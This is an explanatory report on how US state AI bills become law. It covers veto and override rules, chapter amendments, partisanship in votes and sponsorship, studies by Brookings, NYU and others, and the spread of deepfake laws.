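# Cross-party coalitions and governors' vetoes in US state AI legislation

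## How a state AI bill becomes law, and how a governor can stop it

State legislatures, not Congress, have written most US law on artificial intelligence. Their bills range from bans on fake sexual images to safety rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Many pass with votes from both Democrats and Republicans, but governors have vetoed some of the best-known ones. There are four competing explanations for why one bill becomes law and another does not: the legislators' party, the bill's subject, lobbying by unions and companies, and the governor who decides on it. Testing these explanations requires knowing how a state makes a law, because a bill can fail at several points and a governor can stop or change it in ways other than a plain veto.

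The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counts state AI laws every year. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) reports that states enacted 159 in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the center's director, reports 109 by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Forty-six states passed at least one AI law in 2025, and 29 had passed one in 2026 by July. The final 2026 figure will be higher. California had enacted none by July but has since passed several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association.

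Other totals differ because there is no agreed definition of an "AI-related" law. In *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the lobbying-services firm MultiState counted 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted in 2025, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, including state budgets, and found that only 33 placed specific duties on AI developers or deployers. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how heavily states regulate AI companies.

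### What the bills do

Deepfake bills restrict realistic synthetic audio, images or video of a real person. Hayden counts 82 that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Some punish sexual images made without consent, and others widen a person's rights over their own likeness. In 2024, for example, Tennessee added voice to the traits its law protects.

Driverless-vehicle bills set the rules for self-driving cars and trucks on public roads. The most contested bills would require a safety operator, a trained human who is aboard and able to take over.

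Bills on automated employment decisions cover employers' use of automated decision systems to hire, fire or set pay. These systems are software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person. Illinois, for example, bars employers that use predictive analytics from discriminating against applicants by race, either directly or through a stand-in such as a zip code.

Frontier safety bills apply to developers of the most capable general AI models, called frontier models. State law defines these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. California and New York require these developers to adopt a safety framework, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois, the third state in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also requires yearly audits by outside parties.

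### From introduction to the governor's desk

A bill begins when a legislator introduces it. In California, each member may introduce 35 bills in a two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The bill then goes to one or more committees, which hear testimony from supporters and opponents and often amend the text. A majority of each committee's members must vote for the bill before it can move on.

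Next the whole chamber debates the bill and votes. An ordinary California bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, a bare majority of the seats in each. A bill that spends money or takes effect immediately needs two-thirds, or 27 and 54 votes. Virginia has a looser rule. The Constitution of Virginia's *Enactment of laws* requires only a majority of those voting, as long as that majority includes at least two-fifths of the members elected.

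Virginia's clerks must also record how each member voted on final passage. Researchers can use such records to calculate a bill's party gap, which is the share of Democrats voting yes minus the share of Republicans voting yes, in percentage points. If 95 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans vote for a bill, its party gap is 75 points.

A bill that passes one chamber goes through the same process in the other. If the second chamber amends it, the first must agree to the changes. If the first refuses, a conference committee tries to write a version that both can accept. The committee has three members from each chamber in California, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, and in Colorado, according to the Colorado Senate Republicans' *How a Bill Becomes a Law*. Both chambers then vote on the compromise.

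Most bills die in the legislature and never reach a governor. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2026) counts 191,600 bills on all subjects that state lawmakers considered over the 2025–2026 sessions, though about a fifth of states were still in session at the time of the count. Lawmakers sent fewer than 19,000 of these, or 9.7 percent, to a governor, and governors vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills they received. A study of vetoes alone therefore covers a small and unusual group of bills, all of which had already passed both chambers (or Nebraska's single chamber).

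### Signature, veto and inaction

A governor who approves of a bill signs it into law. A governor who objects vetoes it by returning it, with reasons, to the chamber where it began. Colorado requires these reasons. The state's supreme court held in 1992 that the words "disapproved and vetoed" alone did not amount to a veto, according to the case notes to the Colorado Constitution's *Bills Presented to Governor* (2020). Veto messages are therefore the best direct evidence of why a governor objected, though a governor can leave out political reasons.

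A governor must generally accept or reject a bill as a whole. Under the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia, the governor may cut individual spending items from a bill but cannot strike out a definition or a penalty and sign the rest.

A governor may also do nothing, and the result depends on the state and the timing. In California, a bill normally becomes law if the governor has not acted within 12 days. In New York, the same happens after ten days, not counting Sundays, while the legislature is in session. After the legislature's final adjournment, however, a New York bill dies unless the governor approves it within 30 days, under the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014). Killing a bill by leaving it unsigned is called a pocket veto.

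### Overriding a veto

An override is a vote by the legislature to enact a bill despite the veto. Thirty-seven states require two-thirds of each chamber, seven require three-fifths and six require only a simple majority, by MultiState's count. States also differ on whether the fraction is of the members elected or of the members present, according to the state-by-state table in the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Inside the Legislative Process*. If it is of the members elected, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. In a chamber of 100 with 90 present, two-thirds of those elected is 67 votes, and two-thirds of those present is 60.

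Virginia requires two-thirds of the members present to override a veto, and the Constitution of Virginia's *Presentation of bills; powers of Governor; vetoes and amendments* adds that they must include a majority of the members elected. Illinois requires only three-fifths, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Constitution of the State of Illinois*. Kentucky has the lowest threshold of the six states below. The Kentucky Legislature's *Signature of bills by Governor* requires only a majority of the members elected to each chamber, so a governor there can delay a bill but cannot stop it if it keeps that majority.

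| State | Vote needed in each chamber to override | If the governor does nothing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Two-thirds of members | Law after 12 days, or about 30 at the end of a session year | Justia; California State Capitol Museum |
| New York | Two-thirds of members elected | Law after 10 days in session; no law if still unsigned 30 days after final adjournment | New York State Senate |
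| Illinois | Three-fifths of members elected | Law after 60 days | Illinois General Assembly |
| Virginia | Two-thirds of members present, including a majority of those elected | Law after 7 days in session, or 30 after adjournment | Constitution of Virginia |
| Colorado | Two-thirds of members elected | Law after 10 days in session, or 30 after adjournment | Colorado Constitution |
| Kentucky | Majority of members elected | Law after 10 days, in session or after adjournment | Kentucky Legislature |

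Legislators' chance to override a veto depends on timing as much as on the vote threshold. California legislators have 60 days to act on a veto. In Illinois, a bill that the governor vetoes during a recess goes back to its first chamber when the same General Assembly next meets. Colorado's constitution doesn't provide for that return. If the legislature has adjourned, the governor files the bill and the objections with the secretary of state, and neither chamber is in session to reconsider them. Colorado legislators who finish a bill in the last days of a session therefore give up, in practice, their chance to override a veto.

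The National Conference of State Legislatures' *At Least Half of Legislatures Set to Have Veto Proof Majorities* calls a party's majority "veto-proof" when its members exceed the override threshold in both chambers. The term is too strong, since a party with enough votes may still choose not to override a veto, especially if the governor belongs to the same party.

### Rewriting a bill after it has passed

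In Illinois and Virginia, a governor who likes most of a bill can also return it with specific recommendations for change. In Illinois, this power is called the amendatory veto. If a majority of the members elected to each chamber accepts the recommendations, the bill goes back to the governor and becomes law once the governor certifies that the new wording matches them. Passing the original text instead requires the same three-fifths vote as any other override. If neither vote succeeds, the bill dies.

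Virginia's procedure is more complicated. The governor may propose one or more amendments, which legislators may consider together or one at a time. If both chambers accept all of them by a majority of the members present, the amended bill becomes law without going back to the governor. If both chambers instead vote for the original bill by the two-thirds needed for an override, the original becomes law. Otherwise, including when they accept only some of the amendments, the bill returns to the governor to sign or veto. Legislators consider the governor's vetoes and amendments at a reconvened session, held after the regular session, and if the governor vetoes a bill sent back from it, that veto is final.

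In both states, then, once the governor objects to a bill, the legislature needs fewer votes to pass the governor's version than to enact its own. This gives the governor a strong bargaining position, particularly if the bill passed narrowly.

New York's veto clause contains no such power, but the state's governors get a similar result by negotiating chapter amendments. A chapter amendment is a change that the governor negotiates as a condition of signing a bill, and that the legislature enacts in a later bill. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, gives an invented example in which the legislature votes to cut a limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want the bad press of a veto, so she signs it on condition that legislators raise the new limit to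 $12,000 in the coming session.

The governor and the leaders of both chambers settle such terms in private, usually with the bill's sponsors. The legislature passes most chapter amendments between January and March. Until the governor signs the second bill, the first is the law as written. The agreement is informal, and no court would enforce it. Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which a chapter amendment had been blocked or vetoed, although Governor Andrew Cuomo signed none of those that his predecessor, David Paterson, had asked for.

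New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, took this route. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with that of a weaker California law, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in before she agreed to sign, as City & State reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). A tally of signatures and vetoes would count the RAISE Act as signed and leave out most of what the governor did to it.

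### Preemption

Congress can displace a signed state law by passing a federal law on the same matter, because the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme law of the land." This is called preemption. Congress can preempt broadly, displacing nearly every state rule on a subject, or narrowly. Hayden favors narrow preemption and points to a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers.

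In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considers "onerous," as Brennen recounts.

### Three meanings of "bipartisan"

Legislators and reporters often call state AI laws bipartisan, and they do not always mean the same thing.

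A bill has bipartisan sponsorship if it has named sponsors from both parties. A bill with a Democratic author and a single Republican co-sponsor qualifies, even if every other Republican votes against it. By Brennen's count, just under a third of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had bipartisan sponsorship.

A cross-partisan coalition is a group of legislators from both parties who vote for the same bill, whatever their reasons and whether or not both parties sponsored it. An example from outside AI comes from New York. Reinvent Albany notes that six bills passed with unanimous or nearly unanimous support in 2018, when Republicans held the state Senate, and that the new Democratic majority readily passed the chapter amendments to them the following year.

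People also use the word when states under different parties pass similar laws. These comparisons are usually between trifectas, states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Brennen found that six Democratic trifectas and eight Republican trifectas enacted laws on companion chatbots or closely related subjects in the first half of 2026. That winter, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, and Hochul, a Democrat, were both promoting limits on children's use of chatbots, Michigan Public reported in *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026).

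Similar laws in different states require no cooperation between the parties within any one legislature, since each could pass on a party-line vote. Their provisions can also differ. Republican-supported chatbot bills, for example, were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Brennen found that between 2025 and 2026 the two parties moved closer in the subjects they chose to regulate, while the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed.

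## The view that party and ideology decide

The simplest explanation of which state AI bills become law is that AI is becoming an ordinary party issue. On this view, Democrats want to regulate AI companies and Republicans would rather leave them alone, so whether a bill becomes law depends mainly on which party controls the legislature and the governor's office. Ideology, meaning a legislator's place on a left–right scale, usually matches party, but it also separates moderates from the rest of their party.

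Considerable evidence supports this view. Brennen and colleagues listed "deepening partisanship" among their main findings on state technology law in 2025. Democratic-led states prioritized privacy, tax and antitrust, while Republican-led states prioritized children's online safety, data centers and cryptocurrency. Even when both parties took up the same topic, they pursued different goals. Brennen and colleagues expected the divide to deepen in 2026, as some states followed the Trump administration's priorities and others worked against them. Members of Congress also divide largely by party on AI, according to *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, an attempt by the news outlet NOTUS to classify their views.

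The laws that do most to regulate AI companies come mainly from Democratic states. Hayden found 33 state laws that place specific duties on developers or deployers. They came from only 12 states, a few of them Republican. All three frontier safety laws come from states that Democrats control.

If party decides, Democrats and Republicans should vote differently on AI bills, and governors should mostly veto bills that the other party passed.

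### Measuring a party split

If 90 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans vote for a bill, its party gap is 90 − 40 = 50 points. A gap of zero means that the parties supported the bill at the same rate, and a gap of 100 means that every Democrat voted yes and every Republican voted no. The gap is negative if Republicans supported the bill at a higher rate than Democrats.

A bill can have a large party gap and still pass with many votes from both sides. In a chamber of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, the 50-point gap above means 54 Democrats and 16 Republicans voted yes. Those 70 votes would meet a two-thirds threshold for overriding a veto, but the 54 Democratic votes alone would not.

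### Votes from before the surge in AI bills

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied how state legislators voted on AI before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They started from a National Conference of State Legislatures database that listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. For these bills they found 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes.

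Two coders read the bills and sorted them into two groups. Consumer-protection bills guard the public against misuse of AI or promote equal opportunity. One example is a 2022 Colorado bill on government agencies' use of facial recognition. The remaining bills, such as a 2020 Utah measure to set up AI partnerships between universities and companies, mostly promote economic growth.

Party made a difference on the consumer-protection bills. The researchers estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes and a Republican 84 percent. Conservative ideology lowered the chance of a yes vote further. On the other bills, they found no clear pattern by party or ideology. Republicans were not reliably more likely than Democrats to support bills promoting the AI industry.

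These percentages come from a statistical model that compares legislators from different parties who are alike in ideology and other respects. In reality, Republicans are also more conservative than Democrats, so the raw party gap on consumer-protection bills was probably larger than 16 points. Even so, an estimate of 84 percent means Republicans usually voted yes.

The researchers also checked whether AI was becoming more partisan, by comparing votes on AI bills with votes on all other state bills. They used the Rice index, which in its usual form gives the same answer as the party gap. It takes each party's yes share minus its no share, subtracts one result from the other and halves the difference. In the example above, the Democrats' margin is 90 − 10 = 80 and the Republicans' is 40 − 60 = −20. The difference is 100, and half of that is 50. (The formula in the article's footnote drops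 the minus sign from −20 before subtracting, which would score a perfect party-line vote as zero. This is probably a slip in the notation.)

At first, AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote did, but by 2022 they divided the parties more. This is the study's strongest evidence for the party view, but it rests on only 32 roll calls over four years. With an average of eight a year, a handful of contested bills could produce the rise. The researchers say they have no strong theory of its cause.

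In a separate analysis of which states adopted any AI laws, states were less likely to adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators feared seeming to welcome a technology that voters associate with job losses. States under unified Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt them, but this result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. The legislature's average ideology and the state's vote for Trump did not predict adoption.

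The governor's party was not associated with the adoption of AI bills either, which is a problem for the party view. If Democratic governors were more willing to sign AI bills, their states should have adopted more of them, other things being equal. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig 2025) describes how Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, later vetoed AI legislation that he thought would burden smaller models too heavily. A Democratic legislature had passed it, so party alone cannot explain the veto.

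Parinandi himself called the study "already dated because it ended in 2022" in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*. By MultiState's count, legislators introduced more than six times as many AI bills in 2025 as his whole dataset contains. The main counts of bills from 2025 and 2026, by the Brookings Institution and New York University, cover sponsors and enacted laws but not how members voted, so researchers cannot use them to update his estimate of the party gap. That requires roll calls on individual bills, such as those on frontier safety.

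### Why final votes understate conflict

The 32 roll calls can cover at most 32 of the 181 bills, and the missing bills probably differ from those that reached a vote. Committee chairs and party leaders have little reason to schedule a vote they expect to lose. A bill that divides the parties is more likely to die in committee than one both parties like, so no vote of the whole chamber records the disagreement.

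Suppose legislators introduce ten bills. Eight would produce a party gap of 80 points, and two would produce a gap of 10. If only those two reach the floor, a researcher who studies final votes will measure an average gap of 10 points, although the average across all ten bills is 66.

Sponsors also rewrite bills to win votes. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces a 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was unbiased. Opponents denied that the bias existed, and the bill narrowly passed committee. Its Republican sponsor agreed to drop the requirement but keep a rule opening the software's documents to public inspection. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously, so the final vote shows no party gap despite the earlier dispute.

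This problem is limited, because a majority party can bring a divisive bill to the floor and pass it without the minority's help, as Colorado's Democrats did in 2021 with a bill on insurers' algorithms. Some bills also die for reasons unrelated to party, such as lobbying or a crowded calendar. Still, Parinandi and colleagues' figure of 16 points probably understates how far the parties disagreed about protecting consumers from AI.

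### Who introduces AI bills

Sponsorship shows some of the conflict that final votes miss, because it includes bills that did not advance. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) examines 260 bills introduced in 2025, using data that the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, had collected by June 27. Democrats sponsored 173 and Republicans 84. Only three, in Minnesota, New Jersey and Tennessee, had sponsors from both parties. Most of the sweeping bills came from Democrats in states such as California, New York and New Jersey, while both parties showed interest in banning election deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

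The imbalance is larger per legislator, because Democrats hold fewer seats. In the early 2020s, about 45 percent of state legislators were Democrats and 54 percent were Republicans, according to figures in Jacobson and colleagues. At those shares, Democrats introduced about two and a half times as many AI bills per legislator as Republicans did.

Some of this difference may come from staff and time. Langehennig counted AI bills in 43 states in the 2023–2024 sessions and compared the counts with each legislature's "professionalism", a measure of its members' pay, staffing and session length. Democrats controlled both chambers in six of the ten most professional legislatures, and Republicans controlled both in eight of the ten least professional. California, New York and Massachusetts produced many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho produced one each. But Texas, a Republican state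 with a middling professionalism score, had the seventh-most bills.

The earlier data offer little support for the alternative view that legislatures' resources, rather than party, explain which states introduce AI bills. Parinandi and colleagues found that professionalism did not predict whether a legislature introduced AI bills, whereas states that had voted for Trump introduced fewer. On present evidence, party influences who proposes AI laws, even if resources explain some of the difference.

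### Reconciling the counts of bipartisan bills

Brennen (New York University) reports that about a third of enacted AI laws had sponsors from both parties, while Dawson and colleagues (Brookings) found such sponsors on about 1% of introduced bills.

| Source | What it covers | Which sponsors count | Share with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | 260 bills introduced by June 27, 2025 | Not stated | 1% |
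| Brennen | Laws enacted in 2025 | All sponsors | 32% |
| Brennen | Laws enacted in 2025 | Primary sponsors only | 11% |
| Brennen | Laws enacted by July 1, 2026 | All sponsors | 31% |
| Brennen | Laws enacted by July 1, 2026 | Primary sponsors only | 7% |

One reason for the difference is that Brookings counted bills that were introduced, while New York University counted only those that became law. Bills with sponsors from both parties are probably more likely to pass, so they should make up a larger share of laws than of introduced bills.

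That cannot be the whole explanation. Thirty-two percent of the 159 laws enacted in 2025 is about 51 laws. The Brookings dataset has roughly a fifth as many bills as MultiState counted that year, so if it were representative, it should contain about 11 of those 51 laws, plus any failed bills with sponsors from both parties. It contains three in total. Counting only primary sponsors, the same calculation gives about four. Brookings therefore probably assigned each bill to its main sponsor's party and ignored co-sponsors who signed on later, though Dawson and colleagues do not explain how they treated them.

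The two sets of figures are compatible because they use different definitions. Legislators from different parties rarely lead an AI bill together, but a member of the other party fairly often signs on to one that becomes law. The drop from 11 to 7 percent between 2025 and 2026 is too small to show a trend. Seven percent of the 109 laws enacted by July 2026 is about eight laws, and four more would have brought the share back to 11 percent.

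Sponsorship also tends to make a law look more partisan than it is. A bill with only Democratic sponsors can pass unanimously, and in a state where one party has a large majority, most successful bills will have sponsors from that party whatever the subject.

### How Brookings compared the states

The Brookings researchers also looked for the characteristics of states that introduce and pass AI bills. They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which identifies combinations of conditions associated with an outcome and suits small numbers of cases, such as the 50 states.

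In QCA, the researcher first scores each state on how fully it meets each condition, such as "high income" or "Democratic governor." The researcher then groups states that share a combination of conditions, keeps the combinations in which nearly all the states have the outcome, and simplifies them by removing conditions that make no difference. For example, if wealthy states with Democratic governors introduce many AI bills whether their populations are young or old, the researcher removes age and is left with "wealthy, with a Democratic governor." Finally, the researcher calculates coverage, which is how much of the outcome each combination accounts for.

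Several combinations of conditions can lead to the same outcome. The conditions for success are not necessarily the opposite of those for failure, so researchers analyze the two separately.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 385 introduced bills. Two combinations were associated with high numbers of bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Six states, including California, New York and Illinois, fit both. A Republican-leaning electorate was by itself associated with low numbers, as was an older population combined with either low incomes or a Republican governor. Party is prominent in these results, but it overlaps so much with wealth and age that the method cannot measure its separate contribution.

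Party matters less in the same team's study of what happened to the bills. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) followed 386 bills up to October 20, 2025. Few had passed, so the researchers looked for combinations of conditions that went with *not* passing, a category that includes both failed and pending bills. A weak environment for business and start-ups had the most coverage, followed by a workforce with little advanced education. Party appeared only in the two combinations with the least coverage. One was a Democratic governor with a Republican-leaning electorate, which fits the party view. The other was high income with a Democratic-leaning electorate, which does not fit, because on the party view those states should have been the most likely to pass AI bills.

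Passage rates differed sharply by type of bill. Of 114 bills on "responsible governance," which mostly set up oversight of government operations, 44 (38.6 percent) passed. Bills on transparency and trust passed at a rate of 15.5 percent, and those protecting individuals at a still lower rate. These rates are provisional. The researchers classed 80 percent of the transparency bills as still active in October, although most legislatures finish their sessions by July. Many of those bills may have been waiting for the second year of a session, or may have already expired.

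The Brookings data on which bills passed also seem incomplete. Dawson and colleagues counted 22 AI laws by late June 2025, when New York University had already counted more than 100. They recorded no new laws among 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counted 68 deepfake laws for the year, most of them on sexual deepfakes. Different definitions and dates explain some of these differences, but the Brookings records were probably also out of date.

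Denford and colleagues' explanations for their results are mostly speculation, since none of the six conditions in the passage study measures lobbying or legislators' motives. They "suspect" that governance bills pass because few legislators object to them on ideological grounds, and they "speculate" that powerful technology companies persuade legislators in rich Democratic states to stall bills. They don't mark other explanations as guesses, including the claim that fewer bills fail in states with strong business communities because companies help to improve the bills.

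The researchers also suggest that Republican legislatures may stall a Democratic governor's AI bills to deny the governor a political victory. However, they measure party by how a state's residents vote, which does not always match which party controls the legislature.

### What Democratic and Republican states enact

Enacted laws are spread much more evenly between the parties than introduced bills. By July 1, 2026, 61 percent of Republican trifectas and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted at least one AI law that year, according to Brennen. With only about 40 trifectas in the country, a different result in one or two states would have closed that gap. California's later bills will raise the Democratic share, however.

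In September 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, counted 219 AI bills signed into law that year. States that Trump won in 2024 accounted for 136 of them, or 62 percent. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62 percent, so the states he won enacted about as many AI laws on average as the states he lost.

Single-party control may help a state pass laws, whichever party is in control. Trifecta states enacted 89 percent of state technology laws in 2024, according to a Social Science Research Council summary of New York University research. Forty states were trifectas that year, so they would have enacted about 80 percent if single-party control had made no difference.

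However, most of the AI laws enacted in 2025 concerned government's own use of AI or state investment, according to *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A Republican state can therefore pass as many laws as a Democratic one while placing far fewer duties on companies, which is the best defense of the party view against the even spread of laws.

But Democratic control was not enough to pass the most ambitious bills. Dozens of bills in 2025 proposed broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by automated decision systems, and all of them failed, according to Brennen and colleagues. Bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law died in committee in Republican Georgia and Iowa, as the party view would predict. But one also died in committee in Maryland, and another was still in committee in Illinois when Dawson and colleagues wrote,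 even though Democrats controlled both states and did not need Republican votes.

The forecast of a deeper divide in 2026 also proved partly wrong. Besides the chatbot laws that both parties' trifectas enacted, states passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska, led by different parties, both regulated AI-driven pricing. Republican-led Oklahoma, Alabama and Idaho placed new requirements on data centers or their power supply. States had previously done little on that subject except grant tax breaks.

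The party view can explain some of this agreement. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump said the federal government should leave alone certain kinds of state AI law, including those on child safety and data centers. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the order may have made states less wary of them. Republican legislators could therefore have been following Trump even when they passed laws that resembled Democratic ones. The laws on insurers and pricing are harder to explain this way, because consumer protection is not among the exempt subjects Brennen names.

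### When a bill divides the parties

Jacobson and colleagues asked why some AI bills split legislators by party and others do not. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states between late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2 percent of those invited took part, so the survey's percentages are rough.

Sixty-five percent of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For self-driving vehicles, the figures were almost the same, at 28 and 31 percent.

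The researchers then followed several bills through hearings and votes. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties backed a bill requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later a follow-up bill required some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. It included no penalties, and a Republican spoke for it in committee, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties can agree on light requirements such as notice and consent, but tend to split when a bill concerns racial discrimination or calls for stronger regulation. They warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus," because Democrats may accept a weak bill as a first step while Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one.

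Colorado fits that conclusion less well. In 2021 its legislature passed a bill requiring insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or sought major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The vote followed party lines. In 2022 the legislature took up a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. This bill was also strong, and the debate again covered racial bias. But most of the testimony came from academics, all in favor, and only two witnesses spoke against it. The bill passed with votes from both parties, including some from legislators who had vocally opposed the insurance bill.

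## The view that the subject of the bill decides: deepfakes

Party alone cannot explain why Colorado's legislators divided over insurers' algorithms but not over facial recognition. A second explanation is that votes depend on a bill's subject. On this view, a bill against a visible harm with an identifiable victim passes almost everywhere, while a bill that places broad duties on companies divides legislators.

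The argument is mostly about who testifies at the hearing. A girl whose classmates have passed around a fake nude photo of her can describe it to a committee, and nobody wants to defend the classmates. A deepfake bill usually extends an existing crime, so legislators don't have to agree on how to regulate AI, and it costs companies little. A duty to test hiring software for bias is harder to pass, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was the cause, and the companies that would pay for the tests have lobbyists.

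Deepfakes are a good test of this view because one technology causes several kinds of harm. CAID, which tracks state AI legislation, counted 125 deepfake bills introduced in 2025, compared with one in 2022. It considers deepfakes perhaps the fastest-moving and most bipartisan area of state AI legislation. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) examined 319 bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most concerned political or sexual content. If the view is right, the parties should agree most about sexual images, where the victim is easiest to identify.

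### How many states have each kind of law

All but one state had a deepfake law by late July 2026, and 87 percent of the laws dated from 2024 or later, according to the elections website Ballotpedia (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*).

| Kind of deepfake | States that have passed a law | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, adults or both | 48 | Ryan |
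| Sexual images of children | 45 | Hayden |
| Sexual images, with both children and adults covered | 36 | Ryan |
| Election material | 33, including two whose laws are no longer in effect | Ryan |
| Use of a person's voice or likeness | 5 since 2024 | Hayden |

Neither source gives a separate total for sexual images of adults. Together, their figures imply that about 39 states have laws covering them (48 + 36 − 45), though the sources may define these laws differently.

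The number of states that ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on what counts as a ban. Enough Abuse, a child-protection group, counts 45 states that criminalize computer-generated or AI-generated material of this kind. In *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*, Davis (2026) counts 28 that had banned creating it by January 2026. Some of the other laws probably cover only possessing or sharing it.

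Laws on election deepfakes are usually weaker than the laws on sexual images. Most allow a deepfake that carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates even with a disclaimer.

Laws on voice and likeness mostly protect people who earn a living from theirs. Besides Tennessee's 2024 law on voices, Hayden describes a New York law that voids contracts for a digital replica of a performer unless they specifically describe how the replica will be used. Another New York law requires a fashion model's written consent for a replica. California extended similar rights to the dead.

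The counts support the view for sexual images but not for voices. A singer whose voice has been cloned is as identifiable as any other victim, yet few states have passed a law to protect singers from this. One possible reason is that states already restricted the commercial use of a person's likeness, so a new law adds less. Another is that the music, film and modeling industries are concentrated in a few states, including the three above.

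### Who supports the bills

Child-protection groups want criminal law to cover AI-generated sexual images of children. Enough Abuse argues that these images cause children severe psychological harm even though making them involves no physical abuse, and that offenders use them for grooming and sexual extortion. Over eleven days from December 2025 into January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, prompted it to produce an estimated three million sexualized images. About 23,000 of them depicted children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general then appealed to xAI.

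For other supporters, the issue is women's safety. *Non-Consensual Intimate Deepfakes*, a presentation to Alaska legislators, estimated that about 99 percent of intimate deepfake victims are women.

Supporters of the election bills worry about voters as well as candidates. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warns in its *Tracker: State Legislation on Deepfakes in Elections* that a fake video could appear hours before an election, too late for anyone to debunk it. When Maryland passed its law in May 2026, the group used *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* to urge the remaining states to act and Congress not to preempt state laws.

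Performers want control over copies of themselves, and some politicians would give everyone that control. DeSantis backed an AI package that included a ban on using any person's name, image or likeness without consent. He feared that AI could otherwise bring "an age of darkness and deceit," Michigan Public reported.

A legislator who objects to pornography on moral grounds and one who regards fake nudes as violence against women can vote for the same deepfake bill, which makes a cross-party coalition easy to build.

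The child abuse laws do not fit this view in one respect, however, because many states have amended them to apply whether or not an image shows a real child, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. Legislators thus banned images generated entirely by computer, which have no identifiable victim. Disgust at the material and fear of what its users might do seem to be enough reason for a ban.

### How legislators voted

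In 2026, Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 across both chambers to ban "nudification," the use of AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Each party has about 100 members in the legislature, so support differed between the parties by at most about one percentage point. In Republican-led Tennessee, the 2024 law on voices passed the House 93–0 and the Senate 30–0.

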